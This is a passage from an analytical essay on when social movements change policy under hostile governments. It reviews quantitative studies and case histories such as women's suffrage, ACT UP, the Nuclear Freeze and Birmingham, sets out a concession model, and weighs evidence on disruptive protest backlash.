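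Two articles tested for interactions of this kind and found none that were statistically significant. Soule and Olzak studied which states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination, and Giugni studied the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements.

Forty-seven out of 50 is strong support for the idea that context matters. It is much weaker support for the prescription, because an effect would count as dependent on partisan context whether protest worked better under hostile regimes or friendly ones. The reviewers illustrate the pattern with a movement that mobilises during a favourable political alignment, which fits the amplification view at least as well as their own.

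The sample also leans towards large, prominent movements. Of the 54 movements examined, 31 belonged to five of the most prominent American movement families, and 22 of those were about civil rights for black Americans or women's rights. Only 3 of 24 analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism found weak or no influence, whereas 13 of 30 analyses of other movements found weak, no or negative influence. A small movement should expect worse odds than 50 in 54, and that figure is probably too high even for large movements, because journals are more likely to publish a finding of an effect than a finding of none.

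### Does protest need friends?

Marco Giugni has done the most to develop the amplification view, which he calls the "joint-effect model". Under this model, protest changes policy when it coincides with powerful allies in parliament or favourable public opinion, and works best with both. In a 2004 study of ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995, he found that protest together with allies or favourable opinion predicted policy change better than protest alone.

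Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reanalysed these data using QCA. They selected 30 periods, 14 in which a movement protested clearly more than its average and 16 in which it protested clearly less. They checked whether policy had shifted in the movement's favour two years later, or five years later for nuclear power, where plants take a long time to build or close. They concluded that the joint-effect model held, because mobilisation did not bring about change by itself in any country or policy area.

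Their raw data suggest something less tidy. Policy changed after 5 of the 14 periods of high protest and 6 of the 16 periods of low protest, which is practically the same rate. Dividing the periods by the strength of the movement's allies in parliament, with the cut-off that Giugni and Yamasaki used to compare movements, gives this:

| | High protest | Low protest |
|---|---|---|
| Strong allies | Policy changed in 1 of 5 | Policy changed in 4 of 7 |
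| Weak allies | Policy changed in 4 of 9 | Policy changed in 2 of 9 |

More protest was associated with more policy change where allies were weak, and with less policy change where they were strong. This is the opposite of what the amplification view predicts about allies. But it is weak evidence, because reclassifying two or three periods would eliminate the pattern.

The conclusion that mobilisation never works alone is also fragile. In the comparison of movements, environmental policy changed after the Swiss protests of 1985–86 and the American protests of 1987–90, although neither movement had strong allies or favourable public opinion. In the comparison of countries, both periods count as having favourable opinion, so the same movements appear to have succeeded with help. Public support was the same in both analyses, at 54% in Switzerland and 58% in the United States, but Giugni and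 Yamasaki had lowered the threshold for favourable opinion from 63% to 53% for Switzerland and 48% for the United States. They did so because levels of opinion differ between countries, and they warn that small changes in measurement can alter QCA results.

Evidence on American protest as a whole gives the amplification view better support. Petrow, in *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System*, used New York Times reports to total the quarterly attendance at liberal protests in Washington from 1972 to 1995. A protest of a million people was associated with a rise of about two points in the liberalism of voting in each chamber of Congress, and the effect was larger when Democrats held more seats. Protests also moved public opinion further in a liberal direction when more of the electorate identified as Democrats.

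The seat results are shaky, since they are significant only at the 10% level on a lenient one-sided test. Petrow also measured changes from one quarter to the next, so strictly speaking the estimates are about protests that coincided with Democratic gains, not long periods of Democratic control. Most quarters had little or no protest in Washington, so much of the result depends on a few enormous marches. One quarter in 1993 accounts for about 1.6 million participants. When Petrow counted protests instead of participants, the main effects were no longer significant.

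Petrow presents these findings as confirming political mediation, whereas Giugni uses similar findings to support a rival to Amenta's version of it. Both readings are possible because a march usually exerts limited pressure, so Petrow was comparing limited pressure in friendlier and less friendly conditions, and everyone agrees that it should work better in the friendlier ones. Giugni and Yamasaki counted protest events without ranking them by what officials stood to lose. Neither study can show whether a credible electoral threat adds more against opponents or among friends.

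Amenta and Elliott came closer to comparing the two views directly by testing both on the pension data. They defined the amplification view as a combination of conditions: a mobilised movement, a Democratic regime and public support, with no obstacles. That combination did not appear in 1936–38, and the closest match in 1947–49, Oklahoma's, also included assertive action. Amenta and Elliott still count their results as support for both views, because one of the 1936–38 combinations includes both assertive action and public support. But that combination occurred in states without Democratic regimes. It suggests that pressure may need a sympathetic public, but it is no evidence that pressure needs sympathetic officials.

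### Strong tactics get the hard cases

Movements don't choose their tactics at random. Activists often try a petition first and turn to stronger tactics after officials have refused, so they tend to use the stronger tactics on the most stubborn officials. A raw comparison of success rates will therefore understate how effective those tactics are.

Suppose 100 campaigns each begin with a petition, and 40 win. Of the 60 that officials turn down, 20 give up and 40 escalate to an electoral threat, which wins 10 more. The success rate is then 67% (40 of 60) for campaigns that used only a petition and 25% (10 of 40) for those that escalated. All 10 of the escalated campaigns' victories came from officials who had already rejected a petition, so the lower rate doesn't show that escalating was a mistake.

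Something similar may explain an odd result for the peace movement. In Giugni and Yamasaki's data, American military policy did not shift in the direction the movement wanted after its peaks of protest in 1981–83 and 1990–91, but it did after the lulls of 1975–78, 1987–89 and 1992–93. It is more plausible that people marched when their government was arming or fighting, and stayed at home when the danger seemed to have passed, than that their marches kept military budgets up.

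The bias can also run the other way. A movement able to run three election campaigns will probably choose races it expects to win, and a movement strong enough to frighten politicians is probably popular for reasons that would have helped it anyway. The pension studies seem more prone to this error. For the early period, Amenta and Elliott measure assertive action by endorsed candidates who won, so a state where the Townsend Plan fought hard and lost every race would count as having none. Amenta and colleagues do cite earlier research showing that the Plan's mobilisation improved its endorsed candidates' chances of election, which suggests that it did more than pick winners. Controlling for public opinion also helps, but the poll used for this had only about 3,000 respondents, or some 60 per state.

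To get around this problem, researchers would need a factor that made strong tactics easier to use in some places and had no other connection with what officials wanted. Rules on citizens' initiatives come fairly close, because they give a movement an assertive option whether or not the legislature has just refused its demands. But these rules are most common in western states, and most of the states that were generous early on were also western, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

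### How much rests on one movement

The three studies that compare strategy with context most directly, from 1999, 2005 and 2019, all cover the same movement in the same two decades. Amenta is an author of each, and the 2019 study mainly reuses the 2005 data. Their agreement suggests that the calculations are sound, but it doesn't independently confirm the theory.

The pension movement was also unusual. Amenta and Elliott describe older people as a sympathetic constituency and caution that this limits how far the findings apply to other issues. The Townsend Plan was one of only 57 voluntary associations in American history to enrol at least 1% of the adult population. The federal government also matched what states paid under Old Age Assistance, so a state that raised its pensions paid only part of the cost. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the cost of conceding was lower than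 for most demands of that size.

Even with these advantages, pressure did not reliably help. In a separate study, Amenta (2022) found that the movement changed the ideas in old-age policy only in some cases and that its actions sometimes backfired.

Unions pursued a related goal, so their experience offers a partial test of the prescription outside the Townsend Plan. McCarthy (2014) found that organised labour played a critical part in building the American system of old-age security, but that electoral activity was not enough to raise Social Security's replacement rate, the share of a worker's former earnings that the pension replaces. Political institutions shaped what the unions could achieve. The finding fits a theory in which assertive action does not guarantee success, but does not show whether the unions' electoral work gained them more when their opponents were in power than when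 their allies were.

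## How have movements fared under hostile national governments?

Case histories show which people a movement threatened, what it threatened them with and what they did next, details that the statistical tests mostly leave out. They can't settle whether the prescription is right, because we can't know what would have happened without, for example, the 1917 pickets outside the White House. Most of the movements described here wanted something from national leaders who opposed them or had other priorities.

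### Punishing the party in power

When Woodrow Wilson became president in March 1913, his Democratic Party controlled both chambers of Congress. Behn recounts in *Woodrow Wilson's Conversion Experience* (2004) that Wilson had told an aide in 1911 that he was "definitely and irreconcilably opposed" to votes for women. In office he held that each state should decide. Many southern Democrats were more firmly opposed, because they thought a federal amendment would threaten white supremacy. A constitutional amendment needed approval from two-thirds of each chamber and then from 36 states, so its opponents could stop it without a majority. Two suffrage leaders, in a history included in Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, name these southerners as the main cause of decades of inaction in Congress.

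The larger suffrage organisation, the National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA), avoided taking sides between the parties. Alice Paul and Lucy Burns, who had gone to jail with militant suffragists in Britain, ran NAWSA's congressional committee for a year and then broke away. Their Congressional Union, which became the National Woman's Party, borrowed the British rule of holding the party in power responsible. In 1914 and 1916 the Union asked women in the western states where they could already vote to oppose every Democrat, including those who supported suffrage, until the party passed the amendment. In the spring of 1916 it sent campaigners on a five-week rail tour to make this appeal to women who could vote, who numbered four million according to the Library of Congress's *Shall Not Be Denied*.

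The evidence that this hurt the Democrats is weak. HistoryNet credits the Union with defeating 20 Democrats in 1914, but Behn attributes the Democrats' losses that year mainly to the decline of the Progressive Party, whose voters were returning to the Republicans. In 1916 Harriot Stanton Blatch, a leading campaigner, promised to deliver 500,000 votes against the Democrats. By early 1917 the Woman's Party had 14,277 members in the states where women could vote, and Wilson had carried most of those states. Membership doesn't measure votes, but Wilson's advisers had told him beforehand not to worry about western women abandoning him over this one issue. The response when the Woman's Party asked 20,000 women voters for money suggested the same, since most of those who replied were hostile. One Kansas woman wanted to know the Republican candidate's views on child labour, military service and taxes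 before she would consider voting for him.

The threat was also poorly targeted. The Union opposed western Democrats even if they voted for the amendment, so supporting it did not protect them, and the southern Democrats who were blocking it had no women voters to fear. In 1914 the Union campaigned against Senator Charles Thomas of Colorado even though he had repeatedly voted for the amendment, and he won. Representative Hayden of Arizona, another long-time supporter, later refused the Woman's Party's request to delay a vote that the amendment was sure to lose. He told its lobbyist that he favoured anything the party opposed, because it had fought him in his last campaign.

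Paul answered that she was threatening the party as a whole. If its leaders thought they might lose the West, she reasoned, they would make the party's other members support the amendment. This made sense in Britain, where a governing party can usually pass what its leaders want. NAWSA's leaders objected that an American amendment needed votes from both parties, so the movement couldn't risk making an enemy of either.

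The pressure did draw attention to the federal amendment, which had been close to dead when Paul and Burns arrived. In 1913 a Senate committee reported it favourably for the first time in two decades, and in March 1914 the full Senate voted 35 to 34 in favour, 11 votes short of what it needed. Eleanor Flexner, a historian who thought NAWSA had found the better route, still credited Paul's group with putting the federal amendment back at the centre of the campaign. In 1916 the Republican candidate for president, Charles Evans Hughes, endorsed the amendment, and even Behn says the Union convinced him to.

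In January 1917 the Union and the Woman's Party began picketing the White House, which no political group had done before. Wilson at first waved to the women as he drove past. After the United States entered the First World War in April, the women kept picketing and pointed out that he was defending democracy abroad while denying it to them at home. Police began arresting them in June. According to the Library of Congress's *Historical Overview of the National Woman's Party*, about 2,000 women picketed between 1917 and 1919, police arrested 500 of them, and 168 went to jail, where guards force-fed many of those who went on hunger strike. Wilson endorsed the amendment on 9 January 1918, and the House passed it the next day.

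Historians disagree about what changed Wilson's mind. Lunardini and Knock, in *Woodrow Wilson and Woman Suffrage*, hold that suffragists converted him and that he then became a crucial advocate. In separate work, Lunardini gives most of the credit to the campaigns against Democrats. Behn gives it to NAWSA, which supported the war and disowned the pickets, and argues that the picketing did more harm than good. Her best evidence is that members' letters to the Woman's Party headquarters mostly described bad coverage in their local papers. The National Park Service's *Alice Paul, Woodrow Wilson and the Battles for Liberty* takes the opposite view, that the arrests won sympathy for the amendment and put off only a minority of earlier supporters. *Women and the War Effort* attributes Wilson's change of mind to his wanting women's help in the war and their votes to keep his party in power.

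These explanations are hard to separate because the events happened within a few months of each other. In early November 1917, New York, the state with the largest House delegation, voted to enfranchise women. The worst treatment of the prisoners came just after the vote, and Wilson's endorsement came about two months after it.

New York was part of NAWSA's strategy. At a convention in September 1916, NAWSA president Carrie Chapman Catt had set out a plan to concentrate on states that suffragists could win, because members of Congress from those states were more likely to support a federal amendment. She also planned to keep the other state organisations alive for the ratification campaign. She invited Wilson to the convention, where he said of the movement that "we shall not quarrel in the long run as to the method". The association's lobbying could be very polite. Helen Gardener, who dealt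 with Wilson, disliked being called a lobbyist and rarely went to see a legislator without a formal introduction, according to Library of America (2020).

NAWSA put heavy pressure on Congress, so the suffrage victory does not show that limited pressure was enough. Every state victory gave women the power to remove members of Congress, a far heavier sanction than a picket line, and NAWSA was willing to use it. In October 1918 the Senate rejected the amendment by two votes, the day after Wilson pleaded for it there in person. NAWSA then campaigned against four senators from both parties who opposed suffrage, and two of them lost their seats in November. Unlike Paul's campaign, this one punished only opponents, so a senator could escape it by changing his vote.

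The election also gave Republicans control of Congress. The outgoing Senate rejected the amendment again in February 1919, a day after about 100 women marched to the White House and burned Wilson in effigy. The new Senate passed it in June with two votes to spare, and the 36th state ratified it in August 1920. Winning over the president had not been enough, and some of the obstacle disappeared only when control of Congress changed.

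The two organisations probably helped each other more than either admitted. In July 1916, when Catt asked for a meeting, Wilson wrote on the memo, "Are these ladies of the 'Congressional Union' variety?" He agreed to see them after an aide explained that they came from the more conservative organisation, so the contrast with Paul's group probably helped NAWSA get the meeting. Paul's group seems to have done most for the cause by forcing the amendment onto the agenda, and much less by punishing candidates at the polls.

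### Pressing an agency that can act alone

AIDS activists in the late 1980s regarded President Ronald Reagan as an enemy. Milkis and Tichenor report in *Rivalry and Reform* that members of the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) called him a "monster" who was doing nothing urgent to prevent the deaths of gay men. People with the disease often had a year or two to live, so they could not wait for another president. But much of what the activists wanted required neither the president's support nor a new law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines Americans can buy, and it could change many of its own procedures.

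ACT UP formed in New York in March 1987, the same month the FDA approved AZT, the first drug for AIDS, which cost around $10,000 a year. Testing and approving a new drug usually took most of a decade. People who were dying wanted to try drugs that had passed early safety tests, and many objected to trials in which some patients received a placebo.

On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 people surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and largely shut it down for the day. Police arrested about 175 of them. The protesters had prepared for weeks, with teach-ins on drug regulation and a handbook that explained how the agency worked and what it should change, so they were likely to give specific answers when reporters asked what the FDA should do. They demanded faster drug approval, an end to placebo trials for people with life-threatening illness, and trials that admitted women,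 drug users and people of colour.

Ten days later the FDA published rules to speed up the development of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. The protest can't have caused them, because officials had been working on them since the summer of 1988 at the request of a White House task force on deregulation. That summer the agency had also begun letting patients import small amounts of unapproved drugs for their own use. An earlier rule that widened access to experimental treatments was already under way when ACT UP was founded.

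The activists can more plausibly take credit for the changes that followed. They proposed a "parallel track", under which patients who couldn't join a trial could get the experimental drug from their doctors while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, endorsed the idea in June 1989. That autumn the manufacturer of ddI, the second major AIDS drug, began giving it to patients on these terms, and more than 20,000 people eventually received it before approval. Activists also won seats on the committees that planned government trials. In 1992 the FDA made the parallel track formal policy. It also adopted "accelerated approval", which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as a blood count, and require proof of benefit later.

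ACT UP combined protest with scientific expertise, which other movements often keep apart. Its demonstrations held officials publicly accountable for delays and won the activists a hearing. A smaller group of members learned enough virology and statistics to argue with scientists about trial design, and their proposals gave officials something they could agree to. The sociologist Steven Epstein, who wrote a leading history of this activism, gives much weight to the credibility they gained by learning the science. Fauci later said that the activists had been right about a good deal.

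Faster approval of AIDS drugs was also easier to win than one might expect under a hostile administration. The FDA's staff wanted effective AIDS drugs too, Reagan's appointees liked deregulation, and drug companies had no reason to oppose faster approval. Most of the activists' other demands on the federal government, such as money for care and explicit safe-sex education, met much more resistance. Faster access also had a downside for patients. In 1993 a large European trial found that people who took AZT before they had symptoms lived no longer than those who waited, and some of the activists who had demanded faster approval began asking the FDA for stronger evidence.

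### Majority support without a credible threat

The Nuclear Freeze campaign had the support that ACT UP lacked. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify the other's compliance. That November, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved the idea. Many of the places that approved it also voted for Reagan, who had promised a military build-up.

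Within two years the campaign had mass support. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York's Central Park. That autumn, nine of the ten states that held referendums on a freeze approved it, and polls regularly found about 70% of Americans in favour.

Congress moved more slowly and conceded less. In August 1982 the House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in favour of a version Reagan preferred. It passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, after the midterm elections, by 278 to 149. The resolution was not binding, and amendments had weakened it so that a freeze could lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month, some members who had voted for the freeze helped the House release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected a freeze that October. Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1984, supported a freeze and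 lost 49 states.

The million people in Central Park did not give most members of Congress a reason to fear for their seats. Someone who told pollsters they favoured a freeze might still vote on the economy, as a great many did in 1984. A representative could satisfy such a voter with a symbolic resolution and then fund the missile. Freeze supporters set up an electoral organisation late, and the 1984 landslide ended whatever threat it posed. The referendums had a similar weakness, because the states that approved a freeze had no missiles of their own.

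The historian Lawrence Wittner thinks the campaign changed arms policy anyway. He interviewed Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from 1983, who remembered the campaign as a threat to congressional funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. If so, the administration took the threat more seriously than the election result would justify, but officials act on what they believe at the time. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, argues that the movement pushed Reagan towards negotiations on long-range weapons. Reagan announced his proposals for those talks in May 1982, as support for a freeze was spreading. Congress also capped the MX at 50 missiles in 1985, half the number Reagan wanted.

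But offering to negotiate concedes little, and it may have been a way to defuse the campaign. Reagan also had his own reasons for disliking nuclear weapons and hoped to make them obsolete. The treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles came in December 1987, nearly three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and well after the American campaign had shrunk. European protests had helped inspire the original American proposal, made in 1981, to abolish those missiles. The Freeze did not win the freeze it sought, but it can reasonably claim to have made Reagan sound more conciliatory and left him with fewer missiles than he wanted.

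### Making companies stop resisting

Kevin Young and Michael Schwartz argue in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) that movements can change policy by pressuring the companies and institutions that oppose a law, as well as by pressuring governments directly. Once protest has made it expensive for these opponents to carry on as before, they may lobby less against the law or even begin to support it, and politicians then have less to lose by giving way.

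In the earlier worked example, this lowers the cost of conceding instead of raising the penalty for refusing. The hostile official's cost of conceding was 9. Suppose 3 of that came from angry business donors. If a boycott persuades them to drop their objections, his cost falls to 6, and the weak electoral campaign that failed before is now just strong enough.

The article rests on five instances in which mass pressure on such opponents contributed to a change in government policy. Schwartz and Young, in *Why Targeting Corporations and Government Institutions Can be More Effective than Lobbying*, a summary of the argument for general readers, describe four successes:

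- Strikes in the 1930s and 1940s made large manufacturers prefer the Wagner Act, the 1935 law that protected the right to form unions, to uncontrollable disruption.
- Sit-ins, boycotts and "freedom rides" on interstate buses in the 1960s persuaded southern businesses to accept an end to legal segregation.
- Falling enlistment and resistance among soldiers led many officers to favour or accept withdrawal from Vietnam.
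- Similar pressures on the armed forces contributed to the withdrawal from Iraq.

Schwartz and Young contrast these successes with a failure. In Barack Obama's first term, environmental groups courted a few business leaders and bargained with politicians over a limit on carbon emissions. A bill passed the House in 2009 but stalled in the Senate. Schwartz and Young think the result might have been different if the groups had attacked polluters with boycotts and divestment. That is possible, but nobody tried it, so the case shows only that courting and bargaining failed.

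Birmingham, Alabama, is the clearest example. In 1962 Martin Luther King led marches on the city hall in Albany, Georgia, and won little. He concluded that he should have targeted the shops, because politicians listened to businesspeople. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963*, the plan for Birmingham the next spring was to use sit-ins and pickets to make merchants demand that the city repeal its segregation laws. Black customers stayed away, and the unrest kept many white customers away too. After about five weeks, business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms and to hire some black staff. City officials had conceded nothing, and Eugene "Bull" Connor, who ran the police, was furious with the merchants.

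It is less certain how much the merchants' surrender contributed to the national Civil Rights Act of 1964. The more familiar explanation is that pictures of police dogs and fire hoses turned northern opinion and forced President Kennedy to act. The two explanations could both be true, since the protests that frightened shopkeepers also led to the pictures.

Werner (2014) provides some systematic evidence for the middle step of the argument. Companies targeted by boycotts gave significantly less to political campaigns, and politicians returned a larger share of their contributions. Politicians who return a company's money are presumably also more reluctant to be seen doing it favours. However, campaign contributions are only one way a company can influence a law.

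The main objection is that Young and Schwartz underrate the importance of who holds office. They write that party control mattered much less in their two legislative cases than the changing position of business leaders. But Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when the Wagner Act and the Civil Rights Act passed, so neither case can show that pressure on companies makes a hostile government pass a law. The Vietnam and Iraq wars come closer to showing that movements can succeed under a hostile government, since one Republican president withdrew from Vietnam and another signed the agreement that set a date for leaving Iraq. However, the movements against those wars had help from armed opponents who were killing American soldiers.

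The timing of the Wagner Act also fits the argument poorly. Manufacturers were still fighting the law when Congress passed it in July 1935, and the great sit-down strikes in the car industry came more than a year later. The argument explains well why companies eventually obeyed the law, but it explains much less well how the law passed. The 1934 election, which brought many northern Democrats into Congress, is a simpler explanation. A Boston Review essay on *Levers of Power*, a 2020 book in which Young, Schwartz and Tarun Banerjee develop the argument, makes the related point that elections today may rarely bring large reforms, but the wrong result can do a great deal of damage.

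Even allowing for the objection, a movement under a hostile government can win concessions directly from companies, and some of its opponents may be weaker by the time a more receptive government takes office. The tactic depends on finding a vulnerable company. Birmingham's shops were vulnerable because they relied on local customers, a large share of whom were black. Protesters have much less business to withhold from a firm that sells mainly to other firms or to the government.

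### Changing the venue or waiting

A movement that can't move the national government may be able to get a decision elsewhere. The suffragists succeeded at this state by state because a state could enfranchise its own women without anyone's permission, and because each victory added to their votes in Congress. The Freeze campaign won in more states in a single autumn than the suffragists had in decades, but those states could only express an opinion. Before changing venues, a movement therefore has to ask whether the new one can deliver the benefit itself, or at least change who holds national office.

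Choosing a venue too early can also set a movement back. Four eastern states voted on women's suffrage in 1915, and it lost in all of them. New York's rules allowed another vote after two years, but New Jersey and Pennsylvania made suffragists wait five, which ruled out a second vote in either state for the rest of the campaign. Efforts in different venues can also conflict. While suffragists in Ohio were asking Democrats to support a state referendum in 1914, the Congressional Union was attacking Democrats further west. The head of the Ohio association wrote to Paul three times in a week to complain, and reported that the mayor and the postmaster of Cleveland had withdrawn their support because of the attacks. The referendum failed, though it might have failed anyway.

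Local gains can outlast a national defeat. *Building State-Society Synergy through Sandwich Strategies* (Fox, Robinson and Hossain, 2022) compares 19 cases in the global South in which officials made it easier for excluded groups to organise. In about half, power shifted towards citizens or reformers, usually by a small amount. The openings were often short and closed when the reformers lost their posts. When opponents blocked reform nationally, reformers could sometimes protect it in local bodies that officials and citizens ran together. The cases all began with willing officials, so they offer little evidence on how to create an opening, but they suggest that a movement should use a brief opening to build something that will last after its allies have gone.

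In 1979, officials in Mexico's authoritarian government set up a national network of village food shops for the rural poor, along with some 300 regional councils of local people to oversee deliveries. About a third of the councils became independent of the government. Just over a decade later, the finance ministry proposed abolishing the programme, but the councils' allies in Congress were strong enough to stop it. After thirty years, the shops were still open and a third of the councils were still independent, although the councils had lost their allies inside the government.

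The remaining option is to keep the organisation alive until the context changes, which sociologists call "abeyance". The National Woman's Party is the classic case. Alice Paul drafted an Equal Rights Amendment, which reached Congress in December 1923. Many women's groups opposed it because they feared it would strike down laws that protected women at work. The party kept the proposal before Congress for decades, though its membership was far below its peak of 50,000. It also won smaller reforms, including changes to nationality law in 1922 and 1934, and campaigned successfully for Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work. When a new women's movement arose in the late 1960s, the amendment was already written. Congress passed it in 1972, but it fell three states short of ratification by the deadline.

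Waiting takes less money and fewer people than a mass campaign, and it avoids the risk of provoking a hostile government. But a small, ageing group of loyalists can lose touch with the people it hopes to lead, and no one knows in advance how long the wait will be. Delay also harms some movements more than others. Supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment lost nothing irreversible between one Congress and the next, though the delay was unjust. If ACT UP had waited for a better opportunity, many of its founders would have died before it came.

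### Who was threatened, and how soon they gave way

The table includes one case not discussed above. In 1941 A. Philip Randolph, a black trade union leader, threatened to bring 100,000 people to Washington unless President Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the defence industry. According to Milkis and Tichenor, Roosevelt gave vague assurances for months, then ordered the ban when faced with a march that might embarrass him and lead to violence. Randolph then called off the march.

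| Campaign | Who was threatened | With what | Early gain | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1963 | Merchants | Lost sales | Agreement to desegregate shops | 5 weeks |
| Randolph, 1941 | President | A mass march in the capital | Executive order on defence jobs | About 5 months |
| ACT UP, from 1987 | Health officials | Disruption and public blame | Wider access to ddI | About 2½ years |
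| Nuclear Freeze, from 1980 | Congress and the president | Lost votes, though few feared it | Non-binding House resolution | About 3 years |
| Woman's Party and its predecessor, from 1913 | Democrats, then the president | Lost western votes, then embarrassment | House passes the amendment | Almost 5 years |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the gains differ so much in size. Desegregating a lunch counter is a smaller gain than amending the Constitution, and Roosevelt's order never worked as well as Randolph had hoped. Famous campaigns are also more likely to have succeeded, and many other boycotts must have had no noticeable effect on merchants.

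Still, crowd size explains very little. The Freeze drew by far the largest crowd and got one of the weakest results, while Randolph won concessions with a march that never took place. Concessions came fastest from people who could grant them on their own and who expected to lose something soon if they refused. A shopkeeper facing a boycott saw his losses the same day. A senator who voted against a freeze in 1983 had at least a year before he faced the voters, and by then most of them were thinking about other things.

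## When does stronger pressure backfire?

In the worked example above, pressure could fail but could not do harm, because an official's cost of conceding stayed the same whatever the movement did. Real campaigns can raise that cost. A better version of the rule is that an official concedes whenever

b + p × s ≥ c + r

The new term, r, is the extra cost of conceding that the pressure itself adds. As before, b is the benefit of conceding, p × s is the expected sanction for refusing, and c is the ordinary cost of conceding. The strong electoral campaign moved the hostile official because 1 + 10 is more than 9, but only by 2. If r is more than 2, he refuses.

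Clumsy pressure can also deter an official who was about to help. The friendly official had b = 2 and c = 3, and she conceded to a petition worth 1. Suppose activists block a motorway instead. The blockade threatens her no more than the petition did, but it infuriates her constituents, which makes r = 2. The pressure plus b still comes to 3, but c + r is now 5, so she does nothing.

Pressure can leave a movement worse off in four ways:

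- The public turns against it. Siding with it becomes embarrassing, which raises r, and fewer voters will follow its advice at an election, which lowers p.
- The state represses it with arrests, fines or new laws, so it has fewer people to threaten anyone with next year.
- Opponents organise and attach a sanction of their own to conceding, for example by spending on elections, as the AI industry has done.
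- Officials refuse because giving way would make them look weak, or would teach other groups that the tactic works.

Researchers have studied the first of these far more than the others, mostly through reactions to climate protests.

### Disliking the protesters and rejecting their cause

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how people react to extreme protest, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme actions. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their own politics. They tended to see the actions as immoral, felt less emotional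 connection to the movement and identified with it less.

Later work on climate protest has mostly confirmed that disruptive tactics damage the protesters' image, but not that they damage the cause. Jarren Nylund and colleagues gave 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK descriptions of either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that both samples thought worse of the activists behind the blockade. But the UK sample, which answered more detailed questions, became more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it after reading about the blockade than after reading about the rally. People thought no better of the activists when they targeted a fossil fuel company instead of a shopping centre.

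*The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) describes experiments in which the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt also measured views on the cause separately from views on the particular demand. People who read a news article about a disruptive protest were 10 to 19 per cent more likely to name climate change as a major issue. Readers of one article, about activists who had blocked a road to oppose new motorways in Denmark, became more favourable to new motorways, but their wider concern about the climate did not change.

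Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from a larger British trial. In the trial, 2,573 people each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests, and 649 read none. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from a baseline of 47%, but the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%.

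People can apparently take the problem more seriously while disliking the protesters and rejecting their demands. The Danish result is the worrying one for a movement trying to pass a particular bill, even though the backlash was small.

Protest may also be less likely to backfire on climate change than on less familiar issues. Nylund suggests that climate change is so widely recognised that people can dislike the activists and still support action. When a cause is unfamiliar, a protest may be the first thing many people hear about it, so disliking the activists is more likely to turn them against the cause.

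### Just Stop Oil

From 2022 to 2025, the British group Just Stop Oil blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting to demand an end to new licences for oil, gas and coal projects. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably (33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives). Yet 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue, and public concern about it barely changed during the campaign.

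Just Stop Oil was much better at getting attention than at communicating its demand. In a small, not nationally representative survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Only about 14% of the press articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences.

Support for a ban on new licences fell for a time. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it, but by the end of July 42% thought it right to issue new licences and 27% thought it wrong. By February 2025 supporters of a ban were ahead again. Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government's arguments caused the dip, because Conservative voters moved the most and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. That is plausible, but Just Stop Oil may still have contributed, because the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, used the group in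 those arguments and called Labour its "political wing". Protesters can give their opponents a useful argument without changing anyone's mind themselves.

Studies of real protests often can't detect a modest backlash. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) compared Germans interviewed shortly before and after 29 protests by Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, with people in areas that had no protest. Support for the Green Party was 1.3 percentage points higher afterwards, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the true effect could easily be a gain of 7 points or a loss of almost 5.

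According to Grist, researchers at the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication reviewed 50 recent studies and found that climate protests tended to move opinion towards the cause and did not appear to backfire, even when they were disruptive. For nonviolent climate protest, then, there is good evidence that disruption harms the reputation of the group responsible, but much less that it harms the cause.

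### Can radicals help moderates?

If the public punishes a group but not its cause, other groups in the same movement might benefit. A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's more extreme groups increase or decrease support for its moderate ones.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) looked for this effect in two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate. Each participant read about two organisations. The first either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or used radical tactics, which in the climate experiment meant damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers also varied how radical this group's aims were. The second organisation was always the same moderate group.

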